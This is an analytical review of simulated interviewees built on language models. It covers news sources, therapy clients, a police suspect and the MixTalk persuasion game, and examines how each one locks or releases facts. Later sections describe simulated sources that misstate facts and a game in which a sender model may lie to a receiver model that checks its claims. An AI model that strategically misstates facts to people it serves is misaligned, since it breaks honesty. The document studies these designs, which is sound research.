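2. The model rates how persuaded the source feels, from 1 to 5, given his personality, the conversation so far and its own earlier ratings.
3. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and releases that share of the relevant facts.
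4. The model receives the released facts and words a reply in character.

The rating in step 2 depends on what the interviewer has said. At level 1, nothing in the conversation has helped the source trust her. At level 3, she has repeated phrases that put him at ease, and at level 5 she has acknowledged his feelings, his identity and his specific concerns. The phrases that put him at ease depend on which of eight personas he has. Spangher and colleagues took the personas and the ways of winning them over from journalism textbooks.

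| Persona | How the source talks | What should win him over |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Doubts that he should be talking at all | Reassurance, such as a promise to be fair |
| Avoidant | Gives brief answers and changes the subject | Short, light questions and time to reply |
| Adversarial | Attacks the question or the reporter | Documented facts and persistence |
| Defensive | Justifies his decisions at length | Neutral wording and signs of understanding |
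| Straightforward | Answers clearly and directly | Brevity and openness |
| Poor explainer | Rambles | Patient questions in small steps |
| Dominating | Lectures and wanders off the topic | Respect for his expertise |
| Clueless | Seems confused by the question | Simple questions and firm guidance |

The random number in step 3 comes from a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that set where the draws cluster. Each persona has five such distributions, one for each persuasion level, and the draws tend to be closer to 1 when the source is more persuaded. The model influences the result by judging which facts are relevant and how persuaded the source feels, but the draw determines how much the source reveals.

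Suppose the reporter asks the plant manager, "What went wrong that night, and who was hurt?" Four of his facts answer her question: the burst valve, the two workers in hospital, the inspector's warning and the silent alarm. With parameters invented for illustration, the draw comes from Beta(2, 6) at level 1 (mean 1/4) and from Beta(6, 2) at level 5 (mean 3/4). The software rounds to the nearest whole number of facts.

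| Facts he reveals | Chance at level 1 | Chance at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 59% | 1% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 59% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 21% |

The manager reveals one fact on average at level 1 and three at level 5, but the number varies by chance. If the reporter questioned one manager at each of these levels, the persuaded manager at level 5 would reveal no more than the one at level 1 about one time in twenty. An interviewer that learned from single replies would therefore sometimes misjudge whether a kind remark had worked.

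The software also selects at random which facts the manager reveals. At level 1, he is as likely to mention the inspector's warning as the two workers in hospital, with about a one-in-four chance of each. A real manager would surely reveal the harmless facts first. Sellers in the disclosure models similarly prove good quality and keep quiet about bad. A reporter can infer something from such omissions but not from this manager's, so an interviewer trained on him would not learn to ask what is missing.

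The rule also rewards repeating a question, because facts withheld after one draw stay available and every question brings a new draw. With the same invented parameters, a reporter who repeats her question to a manager stuck at level 1 has learned 1.7 of the four facts on average after two attempts and 2.2 after three, without making him any more comfortable.

The software counts the facts it releases to the model, regardless of what appears in the reply. The prompt instructs the model to include them all, but at levels 1 and 2 it also instructs the model to exaggerate the persona's faults of speech. A poor explainer might mention the alarm in an answer too rambling for a reporter to use, and the interviewer would still get credit for it. The sample reply for an adversarial source who isn't persuaded denies that the project had any delays. A source who copied that reply could state a falsehood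 alongside a fact, and the score would not record the falsehood.

### Checking the source against people

Spangher and colleagues compared the model's persuasion ratings with people's in 72 trials. In each trial, a person played the source, received the source's facts and rated how persuaded they felt after each of the interviewer's questions, using the same 5-point scale as the model. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.43, so one set explains about 18% of the variation in the other. Excluding the adversarial sources raised the correlation to 0.68, or about 46% of the variation.

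With only 72 trials, a 95% interval around 0.43 would run from about 0.22 to 0.60 if the trials were independent, and the uncertainty is larger if the same people supplied many of them. The jump to 0.68 suggests that the model and the people agreed very little about hostile sources. The game treats persistence and documented facts as persuasive for such a source, but a person told "Our records indicate" may feel cornered and answer without feeling persuaded.

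These trials bear on step 2 of the game but not step 3, because they compared feelings of persuasion and not the number of facts that people would disclose at each level. Spangher and colleagues conclude that models playing a source adequately reflect how people share information, which is a broader claim than the trials support. The designers chose the curves that turn a persuasion score of 4 into a generous answer, drawing on textbooks. In the therapy transcripts that Chen and colleagues analysed, clients disclosed only slightly more after an empathic turn, which gives some reason to expect that a realistic curve would be fairly flat.

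A direct test would be fairly easy to run. People could play the source with the same facts and decide for themselves what to reveal. They would need some reason to guard a few of the facts, such as a bonus for each one the interviewer fails to get. The share they revealed at each level of persuasion would provide measured distributions to replace the ones the game now assumes.

### What the interviewers obtained

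Four models each conducted 200 simulated interviews with GPT-4o playing the source. Spangher and colleagues then removed parts of the game to find out what made it hard. In one version, the source no longer responded to persuasion but still withheld facts at random. In another, it revealed every fact that answered the question.

| Interviewer | Without withholding | Without persuasion | Full game |
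|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.7% | 47.5% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.1% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 48.3% | 42.4% |

The figures are the share of the source's facts that the interviewer obtained. Withholding lowers this share by 32 to 38 points, by far the largest effect. Even when the source hid nothing, the interviewers missed 15% to 25% of the facts because they never asked about them.

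Making the source persuadable had a small and inconsistent effect. The two GPT models did slightly better, by 0.6 and 1.8 points, while the Llama models did worse, by 2.9 and 5.9. If results typically vary by about 20 points from interview to interview, chance could produce gaps of up to about 4 points between averages of 200 interviews, and only the smallest Llama model's gap is larger than that. That model may have been tactless enough to lower the source's persuasion level, so that the source withheld facts an indifferent one would have released.

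Spangher and colleagues read the result as a sign that these models were bad at persuading. That seems right but incomplete. The interviewer's prompt described all the personas, told the model to work out which one it was facing and recommended a tone for each, so ignorance of the method doesn't explain the poor persuasion. But the gap between the full game and the version without persuasion also depends on how much the source releases when persuasion is switched off. If that fixed rate is generous, even a tactful interviewer would do no better in the full game.

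GPT-4o obtained the most information from straightforward sources and the least from adversarial and defensive ones, although the adversarial sources were easier to persuade. This is possible only because each persona has its own release curves. An adversarial source with low curves can reach level 4 and still disclose little, so the ranking partly reflects how the designers set the curves.

All the interviewers obtained fewer facts per question as the interview went on. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble adjusting their approach. Any interviewer would see some decline, since each answer leaves fewer facts to find.

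### How journalists ask

Before they built the game, Spangher and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the first part of a real interview, had it write the next question, and compared this with what the host had actually said. A second model sorted both into types such as follow-ups, challenges, changes of topic, and acknowledgements like "I see, that sounds scary."

Hosts made acknowledgements in about 9% of their utterances, rising from 5% at the start of an interview to more than 20% at the end. The model made almost none, whether it had simple instructions, an outline of the interview or a prompt to reason first. In one transcript, the actor Hank Azaria tells a long, funny story about explaining death and babies to his 4-year-old son, and the host replies, "That was great." The model instead generated a question about how the boy's understanding had evolved and whether the family had needed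 to revisit the subject.

The model also stayed on a subject too long. After a political analyst finished discussing a congressional race in North Carolina, the host moved on to Ohio, but the model asked more about the North Carolina candidate's chances.

Two journalists developed the question types but agreed only moderately when applying them (an agreement score of 0.6), and the sorting model scored 0.8 against one of them. Errors of that size could blur the boundary between follow-ups and broader questions, but they can hardly explain a gap between 9% and nearly zero. A former professional journalist also attempted the task, and 35% of their questions had the same motivation as the host's, compared with about 5% for the question-writing model. The gap was much smaller for fitting the context, which 60% of the journalist's questions and 53% of the model's did. Only 8% of the journalist's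 questions were nearly identical to the host's, so the model's rate of about 4% is not a serious failure.

This doesn't show that acknowledgements made the guests say more. Hosts speak partly to their listeners, and "That was great" may serve more to end a story for the audience than to reassure the actor who told it. The rise in acknowledgements towards the end of an interview also fits ordinary politeness. Comparing these transcripts can show that a model sounds unlike a journalist, but an interviewer could sound more like one without learning any more from the plant manager.

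### Interviewers since 2025

Later work has mostly improved how interviewers choose their questions. *YIELD* (2026) collects 2,281 real dialogues in which one person tries to get information from another on behalf of an institution or for a task. Training on them brought several models closer to the way people elicit information, and human evaluators agreed. This addresses the gap between models and journalists, but questioning more like a human doesn't necessarily mean obtaining more facts. *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) trains a policy for choosing questions to ask simulated witnesses in search-and-rescue cases. A language model wrote all the witnesses' replies in advance, some more informative than others. The policy can therefore learn which questions yield the most information, but the witnesses can't become more forthcoming as it questions them.

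Another approach is to plan ahead. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, define the value of an interview as

U = αC − βL + γE,

where C is how fully the answers cover the planned subtopics, L is the burden of the questions, E is how fully the answers cover relevant subtopics that nobody had planned, and the three weights express what the researcher cares about. Every few turns, a planning model simulates several ways the conversation could continue and recommends the one with the highest expected value.

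Suppose the plant manager mentions that the night shift was short of people, when the next planned subtopic is the maintenance budget. For illustration, give both kinds of coverage a weight of 1 and each question a penalty of 0.1. If two questions about the budget would cover 70% of that subtopic, they score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If two questions about staffing would cover 90% of the new subtopic, they score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the planner recommends asking about staffing. If γ, the weight on the new subtopic, is ½ instead, staffing scores only 0.25 and the interviewer moves on to the budget. The earlier Llama model had no such way to decide when to move on from North Carolina to Ohio.

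With simulated interviewees, this planner covered 4.7% more of the topic guide than the best rival system, in fewer turns. In a study that interviewed 70 people from seven professions about how AI was changing their work, participants and others in their occupations rated the planner's interviews as better and more adaptive. Its formula has no term for rapport, although Anugraha and colleagues note that a researcher could add one. Without that term, the planner in effect scores questions as if a good one will be answered. That is reasonable for a volunteer describing her job, but it would probably overestimate how much the manager would reveal when asked about the alarm.

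*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest check of simulated interviewees against people. The researchers ran five AI interviewers, all using GPT-5.4 mini, on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. Each combination of interviewer and topic had 30 human participants, 450 in all. The same interviewers then questioned simulated participants on the same topics, and the researchers compared the simulated and human averages for the 15 combinations on 12 measures. The correlation between simulated and human results averaged 0.86.

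A simulated participant in this system has a short biography, 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high setting for each of six traits, including willingness to disclose. For each interview question, the software retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a model writes the reply. Three experts in qualitative research rated excerpts from simulated participants as no less realistic than those from people. Their ratings of disclosure agreed moderately with the assigned settings (0.51).

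The disclosure setting doesn't respond to persuasion the way NewsInterview's rating does. The prompt for a low discloser describes the interviewer as a stranger "who hasn't earned the private story" but gives no way to earn it, and a medium discloser "may warm up slightly" with time. Ivey and colleagues also left hostile or deliberately uncooperative people out of the simulation, judging them too complex and too rare for a first version. The plant manager would partly belong to that group.

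The average correlation of 0.86 includes measures that depend mostly on the interviewer. The correlation was 1.00 for how often the interviewer said something supportive and 0.98 for leading questions, but almost any partner that keeps talking will bring out these habits. Both correlations were still 0.93 when the simulator's model was replaced with Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model. For the amount of relevant material that participants provided, which depends much more on the source, the correlation was 0.74 with the original simulator (95% interval 0.37 to 0.91) and 0.09 with the small model. The original simulator therefore predicts roughly which interviewers will get more out of willing people, but it hasn't been tested on the harder task of predicting which will win over reluctant ones.

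The comparison also complicates the case for planning. LLMRoleplay, a simpler, scripted system, covered more of the topic guide and drew out more relevant material than the other four interviewers, including SparkMe, with both people and simulated participants. It asked specific questions on every subtopic, pressed for detail when an answer was thin and announced each change of subject. The result doesn't overturn the SparkMe experiments, which used different topics and a different underlying model, but it does suggest that thorough questioning gets most of what a cooperative person has to give. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a related criticism, that interview benchmarks reward interviewers for covering the questions and treat the person answering as equally forthcoming whatever the interviewer does. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a simulator for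 mental health interviews, keeps the facts fixed and lets the interviewer's behaviour influence only whether and how the simulated interviewee reveals them.

People also reacted badly to repeated questions, which NewsInterview rewards because asking again might well produce another fact in the game. Repetition was the most common failure in the worst-rated interviews, human and simulated, especially by a system called InterviewGPT. One participant told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question."

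When asked in detail about a sensitive subject such as discrimination, simulated participants with low disclosure typically told the interviewer they didn't want to get into it, and the interviewer changed the subject. Reluctant people tended to keep their discomfort to themselves and report it afterwards in the survey, so the interviewer was more likely to keep probing. A reporter who practised on the simulated participants would learn to wait for an objection that many real sources never make.

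## Simulated patients, clients and suspects with locked facts

Therapy clients usually have more to guard than guests on a news programme, but language models that play them tend to tell everything. *PatientAct* gives a typical example in which the client is an elderly woman with signs of depression who has faced criticism at work and is in conflict with her partner. An earlier simulator, Patient-Ψ, played her with her whole profile in the prompt. By the fourth turn she explained that she second-guessed everything she said for fear of upsetting her partner, and by the seventh she was planning how to speak up. A trainee who practises with this simulation never has to deal with a client who changes the subject.

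*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) also calls unprompted oversharing a documented realism problem in patient simulation. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports that designers usually make simulated patients cooperative and truthful, whatever the topic.

Better models may not fix this. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training*, whose simulated client is called the Adaptive Virtual Patient, argues that assistants engage by default with whatever the user raises, and that stronger models are typically even more cooperative. It tested only gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model. The agents that Taraz and colleagues studied obeyed a strong, specific ban on one subject almost perfectly, so models can keep a secret. A simulated client must also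 reveal it at the right moment, and designers increasingly leave that decision to a disclosure gate, which unlocks sensitive facts as a trust score rises.

### A suspect who loses his composure

Designers used such scores before today's language models. Bitan, Nahari and colleagues (2016), in *Psychologically based Virtual-Suspect for Interrogative Interview Training*, described a simulated suspect they developed with the Israeli police. The trainee picks a question from a list and fills in details such as a date. The software picks a reply from another list, and the suspect's psychological state sets the odds that the reply is true, false or neutral ("I do not recall").

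The suspect's state consists of three numbers, taken from a theory of personality, for hostility, extraversion and emotional instability. Each question can raise, lower or leave unchanged each number, and a question on a sensitive topic can change them differently. Police psychologists divided the range of each number into green, orange and red zones. When all three numbers are green, the suspect always lies about the crime. When all three are red, he lies 10% of the time, tells the truth 50% of the time and gives a neutral reply the other 40%.

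In the experiment, the three numbers started at 0, 0 and −3, and each question moved them by at most 0.5. The last number turns red below −5, which takes at least five unsettling questions. The other two turn red above 5, which takes at least eleven. An interrogator who wants an even chance of the truth must therefore keep up the pressure for at least eleven questions, and longer if any question calms the suspect.

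Bitan and colleagues asked 24 people to read three transcripts of a burglary interrogation and judge whether a human or a computer had chosen the suspect's replies, from 1 (human) to 5 (computer). The average rating was 2.38 when a police instructor had chosen them, 2.46 for the Virtual-Suspect and 3.83 for random choices. The instructor had to use the same stock replies as the software, so the test compares the choice of reply, not the wording. It used only one transcript of each kind, and it can't show whether a real burglar would tell the truth half the time after eleven hard questions.

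### An openness score that only rises

The Adaptive Virtual Patient, from June 2026, rewards kindness and curiosity. After each of the therapist's turns, a language model scores four things as 0, 1 or 2. Three of them make up empathy: interpretation (showing that she understands the client's experience), emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern) and reflection (restating what the client said, ideally with added meaning). The fourth is exploration, which means inviting the client to say more. The client's openness score then rises by

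0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration),

plus or minus a little random noise. Below 4.5 the client is guarded, from 4.5 she shares specific personal matters, and from 10 she may reveal the most sensitive ones.

| What the therapist does every turn | Gain per turn | Turns to reach 4.5 | Turns to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that scores | 0.03 | 150 | 334 |
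| Asks a generic question, such as "What happened?" | 0.63 | 8 | 16 |
| Asks a generic question and shows slight empathy | 0.83 | 6 | 13 |
| Asks a question that scores 2, without empathy | 1.23 | 4 | 9 |
| Gets full marks on everything | 2.43 | 2 | 5 |

The designers state that a highly skilled therapist reaches 4.5 in as few as six to eight turns, but by their formula she could do it in two. A therapist who keeps asking generic questions and shows little or no empathy would take six to eight. The designers may have had typical scores in mind, since few remarks earn full marks on everything, but a trainee could still get this client to open up without much skill.

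The weight of 3 makes exploration count as much as the three parts of empathy together. This follows Chen and colleagues' analysis of therapy transcripts, in which empathy and exploration were equally associated with disclosure. The designers chose the thresholds themselves and set the multiplier to 0.2 to give sessions a suitable pace. Chen and colleagues linked a therapist's turn only to the client's next reply, whereas this score keeps every gain for the rest of the session.

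The score controls which facts enter the model's context. One of the two patients, Sam, is a teacher in her thirties who distrusts therapists. While she is guarded, the prompt contains only neutral facts, such as that her work is stressful, and tells the model to stay polite and vague. When asked how long she has been in her job, she answers, "A couple of years. It's a job." When the score reaches 4.5, the software adds her fights with her girlfriend and a lesson that went wrong, and at 10 it adds her thoughts of suicide. Her long-term memory starts with only the neutral facts, so she can't recall a locked one.

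### How the adaptive patient did with therapists

Thirteen licensed practitioners and seven students each had four short conversations, two with Sam and two with Alex, a talkative woman grieving for her brother. In one conversation with each patient, the software locked facts as described. In the other, the static version, the model had every fact from the start and no instruction to hold any back. The 80 conversations had 1,033 turns in total. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, played the patients, scored the therapists and rated how much each reply disclosed, from 1 (guarded) to 3 (most sensitive).

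Disclosure by the adaptive patients rose from about 1 to 2 over the first 80% of a session. The static patients began at about 1.7. The designers describe the static patients' disclosure as nearly flat after that, but one of the designers' tables shows it reaching 2.28 at the 80% mark, so the clearest difference between the two groups is in their disclosure at the start of a session.

The designers also checked whether each reply matched the level set by the score. It did in 65.1% of turns for the adaptive patients and 31.1% for the static ones. The static figure means little because the software computed a level for those patients but never passed it to the model, and a random guess among three levels would be right about a third of the time.

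The 65.1% is more informative, especially at the top level. The most sensitive facts were available in 129 turns, and the patient disclosed at that level in only 42 of them. That seems realistic, since patients don't reveal their most sensitive facts in every reply. But 26 of the 68 replies that the rater placed at the top level came while those facts were still locked, probably because the locking rules and the rater's criteria defined that level differently. Alex can mention her brother's sudden death at the middle level, but the rater counted concrete traumatic experiences as most sensitive.

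In the trial, each extra point of therapist exploration was associated with a 0.281 larger increase in disclosure over the patient's previous reply. Each extra point of empathy added 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Empathy did raise the hidden score, but the patient's behaviour changes only when the total crosses a threshold, which rarely happens more than twice in a session. A trainee would therefore get an immediate reward for a good question but hardly any for a kind remark. In real therapy, exploration and empathy had similar associations with disclosure. The static patients had no working score but also tended to disclose more after exploration (0.139, though this could be chance), presumably because patients answer open questions.

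The designers suggest that exploration should have an even larger weight. They recomputed the levels from the recorded scores under other weights and found agreement fell from 65.1% to 57.9% with exploration alone and to 49.3% with empathy alone. This test favours the original weights, because the model had written its replies under the levels those weights produced.

Participants rated the adaptive version of Alex as more realistic than the static one (4.55 out of 5 against 4.20), but rated the adaptive Sam as less responsive to their empathy (2.70 against 3.20). With 20 participants, either difference could be due to chance. Sessions averaged 13 turns, and a patient who stays guarded for most of that time may seem unresponsive.

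Nobody had asked the static patients to hold back, so the fairer test is the replay with a patient told to open up gradually. That patient still disclosed sensitive material in 42% of turns, against 15% for the adaptive patient, and stayed guarded in only 17%, against 53%. Replies varied a good deal between runs, and when the designers regenerated the adaptive patient's replies, the rater gave the same label in only 54% of turns. The gap between 42% and 15% looks too large to come from that noise, but it shows only that one small model paced its disclosures poorly.

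### A lock on each fact

The Adaptive Virtual Patient releases its secrets in layers, so a therapist who unlocks one sensitive fact unlocks all the others at that level. In *PatientAct*, from August 2026, GPT-5.4 splits the client's profile into separate facts and sets a trust threshold for each one. The client will admit to difficulty getting out of bed at a much lower level of trust than a childhood rejection. Each fact also has tags for the topics that make it relevant, and some are flagged to make the client uncomfortable if the therapist gets close to them too soon.

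Trust starts at 2.5 on the 1-to-4 scale from MENTAL-TRUST and changes by 0.25 or 0.5 at a time. The changes depend partly on how the client relates to other people. Anxious clients lose trust quickly when they sense rejection, avoidant clients gain it slowly and dislike pushiness, and clients who both want and fear closeness may lose trust even after a good exchange.

If the plant manager worked this way and disclosed the silent alarm only once trust reached 3.5, the reporter could get there with four slightly good exchanges or two very good ones. A single tactless remark that lowered trust by 0.5 would cancel two of the slightly good ones.

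When the therapist asks about a flagged item that is still locked, the model is told that a sensitive subject is near but not what it is. It can then resist in one of seven ways: very short answers, irrelevant talk, staying on surface details, abstract analysis, hostility, defensiveness, or agreeing with everything without engaging. In her session, the elderly woman twice asked to leave a subject for now before asking the therapist to help her understand why she kept second-guessing things.

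The researchers had the same automated therapist hold 15-turn sessions with PatientAct and three earlier simulators, all running on GPT-4o. People with a background in psychology rated the sessions from 1 to 5 without knowing which simulator had produced them. PatientAct scored 3.82 for quality of resistance, against 3.15 for the next-best simulator, and 4.15 for pacing of disclosure, against 3.65. Patient-Ψ, which has a detailed profile but no changing state, came second on most measures. It beat two simulators whose state does change, so a good profile seems to matter a great deal.

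The researchers then removed parts of PatientAct and had both people and a judge model, GPT-5.4, rate the results.

| Version | Pacing of disclosure (people / judge) | Resistance (people / judge) | Realism (people / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PatientAct | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 3.85 |
| No trust thresholds | 3.22 / 4.33 | 2.88 / 2.95 | 3.32 / 3.67 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 / 4.38 | 2.78 / 2.67 | 3.27 / 3.73 |
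| No modelling of reactions and resistance | 3.75 / 4.75 | 2.98 / 3.45 | 3.55 / 3.92 |

People rated the two versions without working locks about equally, and both well below the full version. This supports locking facts, but it doesn't show that putting the whole profile in the prompt is worse than letting the model retrieve any relevant fact.

The last row shows a risk of using a model to judge simulated sources. The judge preferred that version to the full one on all five measures, but people rated it lower on all five. The correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.37. The researchers suspect that the judge, GPT-5.4, favours text in the default style of its own model family. Agreement among people was also imperfect, at 0.41 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Still, a developer who relied on the judge would have removed the part that made the client's resistance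 convincing to people.

### Facts that the interviewer can't rewrite

A lock controls when a patient reveals a fact, but it doesn't stop the patient from adopting facts that the interviewer suggests. Suppose a patient's profile records five months of low mood and six months of seeing fewer people. The interviewer asks what has changed "during these six months of low mood", and the patient accepts the wrong figure and later uses it to explain how the illness began. *PsyInterviewee* (October 2026) tries to prevent this by letting only the profile establish a clinical fact. If the profile doesn't mention medication, the patient should neither claim nor deny taking any. The software checks each reply against the profile and may have the model try again.

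PsyInterviewee tracks openness, which starts at 0.35, and defensiveness, which starts at 0.20. A remark that expresses empathy or pressure sets a target for each, and each moves a fifth of the way towards its target. A neutral remark changes nothing. If empathy and pressure run from 0 to 1, a fully pressuring remark raises defensiveness to about 0.32, and the interviewer needs three fully empathic remarks to bring it back below 0.20. With continued empathy, openness levels off at about 0.67, whereas the Adaptive Virtual Patient's score has no such ceiling.

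The researchers ran 25-turn interviews with 30 patient profiles, mostly adapted from synthetic Chinese psychiatric dialogues, and two language models judged the results. PsyInterviewee scored 3.68 out of 5 for keeping to the facts with one judge and 2.31 with the other, while the best competing scores were 2.69 and 1.37, respectively. One consequential error lowers a perfect score to 3.2, so PsyInterviewee was still making unsupported claims, at least according to the second judge. Removing the protected facts lowered its score from 3.57 to 1.55.

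One rival, PSYCHE, got the lowest possible score from the second judge for keeping to the facts, but a perfect score for consistency across the interview. It invented details and then stuck to them, so a trainee who checked its answers by asking the same question twice would find nothing wrong.

The evidence that PsyInterviewee adapts to the interviewer is weaker. Two of the four measures depend only on answer length, and a longer answer may contain no additional facts. The first is whether the patient says more to a supportive interviewer than to a neutral or pressuring one, and the second is whether its answers are about as short as people's. Removing the changing state lowered the first by 1.47 points but barely lowered the other three measures. No mental health expert reviewed the judges' scores.

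### Facts that the model never receives

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (November 2026) uses the strictest lock. Its software withholds locked facts from the model that writes the patient's replies. It also removes them before another model updates the patient's memory, because a summary could otherwise bring them back into the conversation.

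It does the same before a model assesses the trainee at the end. This keeps the case unspoiled for another attempt, but it seems to limit the feedback. If the patient's suicidal thoughts stay hidden from the assessor, it can't point out that the trainee missed them.

A learning algorithm chooses how the patient behaves from 672 combinations of feeling, stance towards the clinician, kind of reply and strength. It learns from scores that come partly from a language model, and the disagreement between people and the judge in the PatientAct study is a reason to treat such scores with caution. Clinicians can also supply feedback. The designers describe the work as in progress and report no results.

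Keeping a fact out of the context prevents leaks, but the model then has to answer questions about something it doesn't know. If the reporter asks the simulated plant manager whether anyone inspected the valve while the inspector's warning is still locked, the model might reply that nobody did. The manager would then have said something false without anyone deciding that he should lie, and he would contradict himself once the software unlocked the warning.

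*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultations in Chinese, includes a test of whether a simulated client will admit to not knowing something. The clients answered questions on 72 cases, and experts then repeated some of the questions after removing the relevant fact from the simulator's input. Factual errors were rare, which suggests that a model can avoid inventing facts to fill the gap. "I don't know" is the right answer for a client who doesn't know, but it is false for the manager, who does know. PatientAct's discomfort flag suits him better because it signals that there is something to avoid.

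### Scores that can fall

| Simulator | What moves the score | Can the score move against the questioner? | What the source does before opening up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-Suspect | Each question, by preset amounts | Yes | Lies or gives a neutral reply |
| Adaptive Virtual Patient | Empathy and exploration | No | Stays vague |
| PatientAct | How the client takes each exchange | Yes | Resists in one of seven ways |
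| PsyInterviewee | Empathy, pressure and respect for boundaries | Yes | Hesitates, gives less detail or resists |
| State-aware patient | Considerate or dismissive behaviour | Yes | Behaves as a learning algorithm selects |

In the Adaptive Virtual Patient, Sam's trust score can't fall, so a therapist who has gained her trust can then mock her, and the next open question may still lead her to reveal one of her most sensitive facts. A trainee could learn from this to build trust early and rely on it later without maintaining it. In the MENTAL-TRUST counselling sessions, falls in trust cancelled out the rises on average, so a score that can't fall would miss about half of the change in trust.

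A score that only rises is easier to check, though, and does less harm when the software misreads a remark. If a simulator takes a clumsy but kind sentence for a dismissive one, a falling score penalizes the trainee for something she didn't do, and she can't find out why the client has become less open. PatientAct and the state-aware patient both depend on the software's interpretation of the trainee's remarks at every turn.

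A simulation in which trust can fall also needs a record of what the source has already said. If the manager has told the reporter about the alarm and she then insults him, he may refuse to say more, but he can't take back what he told her. PsyInterviewee and the state-aware patient keep a record of disclosed facts for similar reasons.

### What the rules teach about real sources

The same reporter would learn opposite lessons about interviewing the plant manager from the Virtual-Suspect and the Adaptive Virtual Patient. The Virtual-Suspect tells the truth once enough questions have broken his composure, while the Adaptive Virtual Patient opens up in response to empathy and open questions. Both behaviors are programmed, so neither is evidence about real managers. There is some reason to doubt that pressure makes lies rarer, as it does in the Virtual-Suspect. In the experiment by Zhan and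 colleagues, people gave more false personal details to the pushier chatbots than to the empathic one, although they were protecting their privacy, not hiding a burglary.

Human sources also talk differently from simulated ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models answer 1,095 clinician turns from 21 transcripts in which actors played patients with breathing problems. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. Two models came close, but several averaged 36 to 41 words, and one averaged 90. Every model's replies were closer in meaning to the clinician's questions than the actors' were.

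The second difference matters for locked facts because a person who wanders off the question sometimes reveals something nobody asked about. A simulator that unlocks only facts relevant to the question can't do this, so a reporter who trains on it gets no practice in noticing slips. The comparison was with actors, who had a script and nothing at stake, so real patients may wander more or less.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares the answers of simulated psychiatric patients with those of real people who have the same total score, and finds differences on individual items that don't appear in the totals. Similarly, a simulated manager could reveal three of his six facts, as real managers might on average, but not the three that real managers would reveal.

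These simulators may still be good for practice. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study in which practice with simulated clients improved the measured skills of more than ninety novice counsellors. That supports simulated practice in general, but the PatientAct researchers say they haven't tested whether more realistic clients make better trainees, so this work doesn't yet show how much the locked facts add.

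PatientAct's thresholds would be fairly easy to check. GPT-5.4 set them so that clients mention trouble getting out of bed long before a childhood rejection. The MENTAL-TRUST sessions have trust ratings for each turn, so researchers could record the rating when each patient first raised each kind of subject. The comparison would be somewhat circular, because the ratings depend partly on what the patients disclosed. But the order in which the subjects came up doesn't depend on the ratings, so it could be used to test a model's guesses about that order.

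## Persuasion games in which the model chooses what to disclose

In a simulation with locked facts, a manager keeps quiet about the inspector's warning because the software hasn't released it yet. Other experiments give the model every fact from the start and tell it how its payoff depends on what the other side comes to believe. The model then decides what to state, leave out or misstate, and researchers can compare its choices with the predictions of game theory.

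The most detailed of these experiments is MixTalk, the game between two language models that *Verification Required* introduced in February 2026.

### The rules of MixTalk

The sender holds 12 or 24 private attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver has tools to check half of them but not the rest. The same rules apply in three settings, which pair a job applicant with a recruiter, a patient with an insurer's claims screener, and a used-car seller with a buyer. The car buyer, for example, can check the service record and mechanical condition but not the expected reliability or the comfort of the ride.

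Both sides know what the other wants, what each check costs and which attributes tend to go together. A complete service record, for instance, is a sign of a reliable car, so one checkable fact can change the buyer's mind about something she can't check.

A game has three steps:

1. The sender sees all the true values and sends one message. It lists claims about as many attributes as the sender likes and adds a short statement, such as a cover letter.
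2. The receiver reads the message and may run a few checks, at most two to four in the 12-attribute games and three to eight in the 24-attribute games.
3. The receiver estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

The receiver's score starts at 1 and falls with the errors in its estimates and the penalties for its checks. For some attributes, the sender scores only if the receiver's estimate is exactly right, while for the others its score rises with the estimate, regardless of the true value. The sender also loses points for every claim it makes, true or false.

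Some checks give unreliable results. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole persuasion score for that game and is still charged for its claims, while the receiver gets full marks for accuracy. Catching a lie is therefore worth more to the receiver than it would be to an interviewer, since a reporter who catches the manager lying about the alarm still doesn't know about the inspector's warning.

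### A small game

In an invented game with four equally weighted attributes, a man is selling a car that rates 1 for service record, 3 for condition, 1 for reliability and 2 for ride comfort. He wants the buyer to give high estimates for everything except comfort, where he scores only if her estimate is correct. Each claim he makes lowers his score by 0.05. She can run one check, on the service record or the condition, which lowers her score by 0.1. She checks only things he has claimed, believes any claim she hasn't checked, and guesses 2 for anything he leaves out.

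| What the seller claims | His score | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| All four true values | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| The true condition and comfort, nothing else | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| The true condition and comfort, and a reliability of 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| The same, and a service record of 4, which she doesn't check | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same, and a service record of 4, which she checks | −0.20 | 0.90 |

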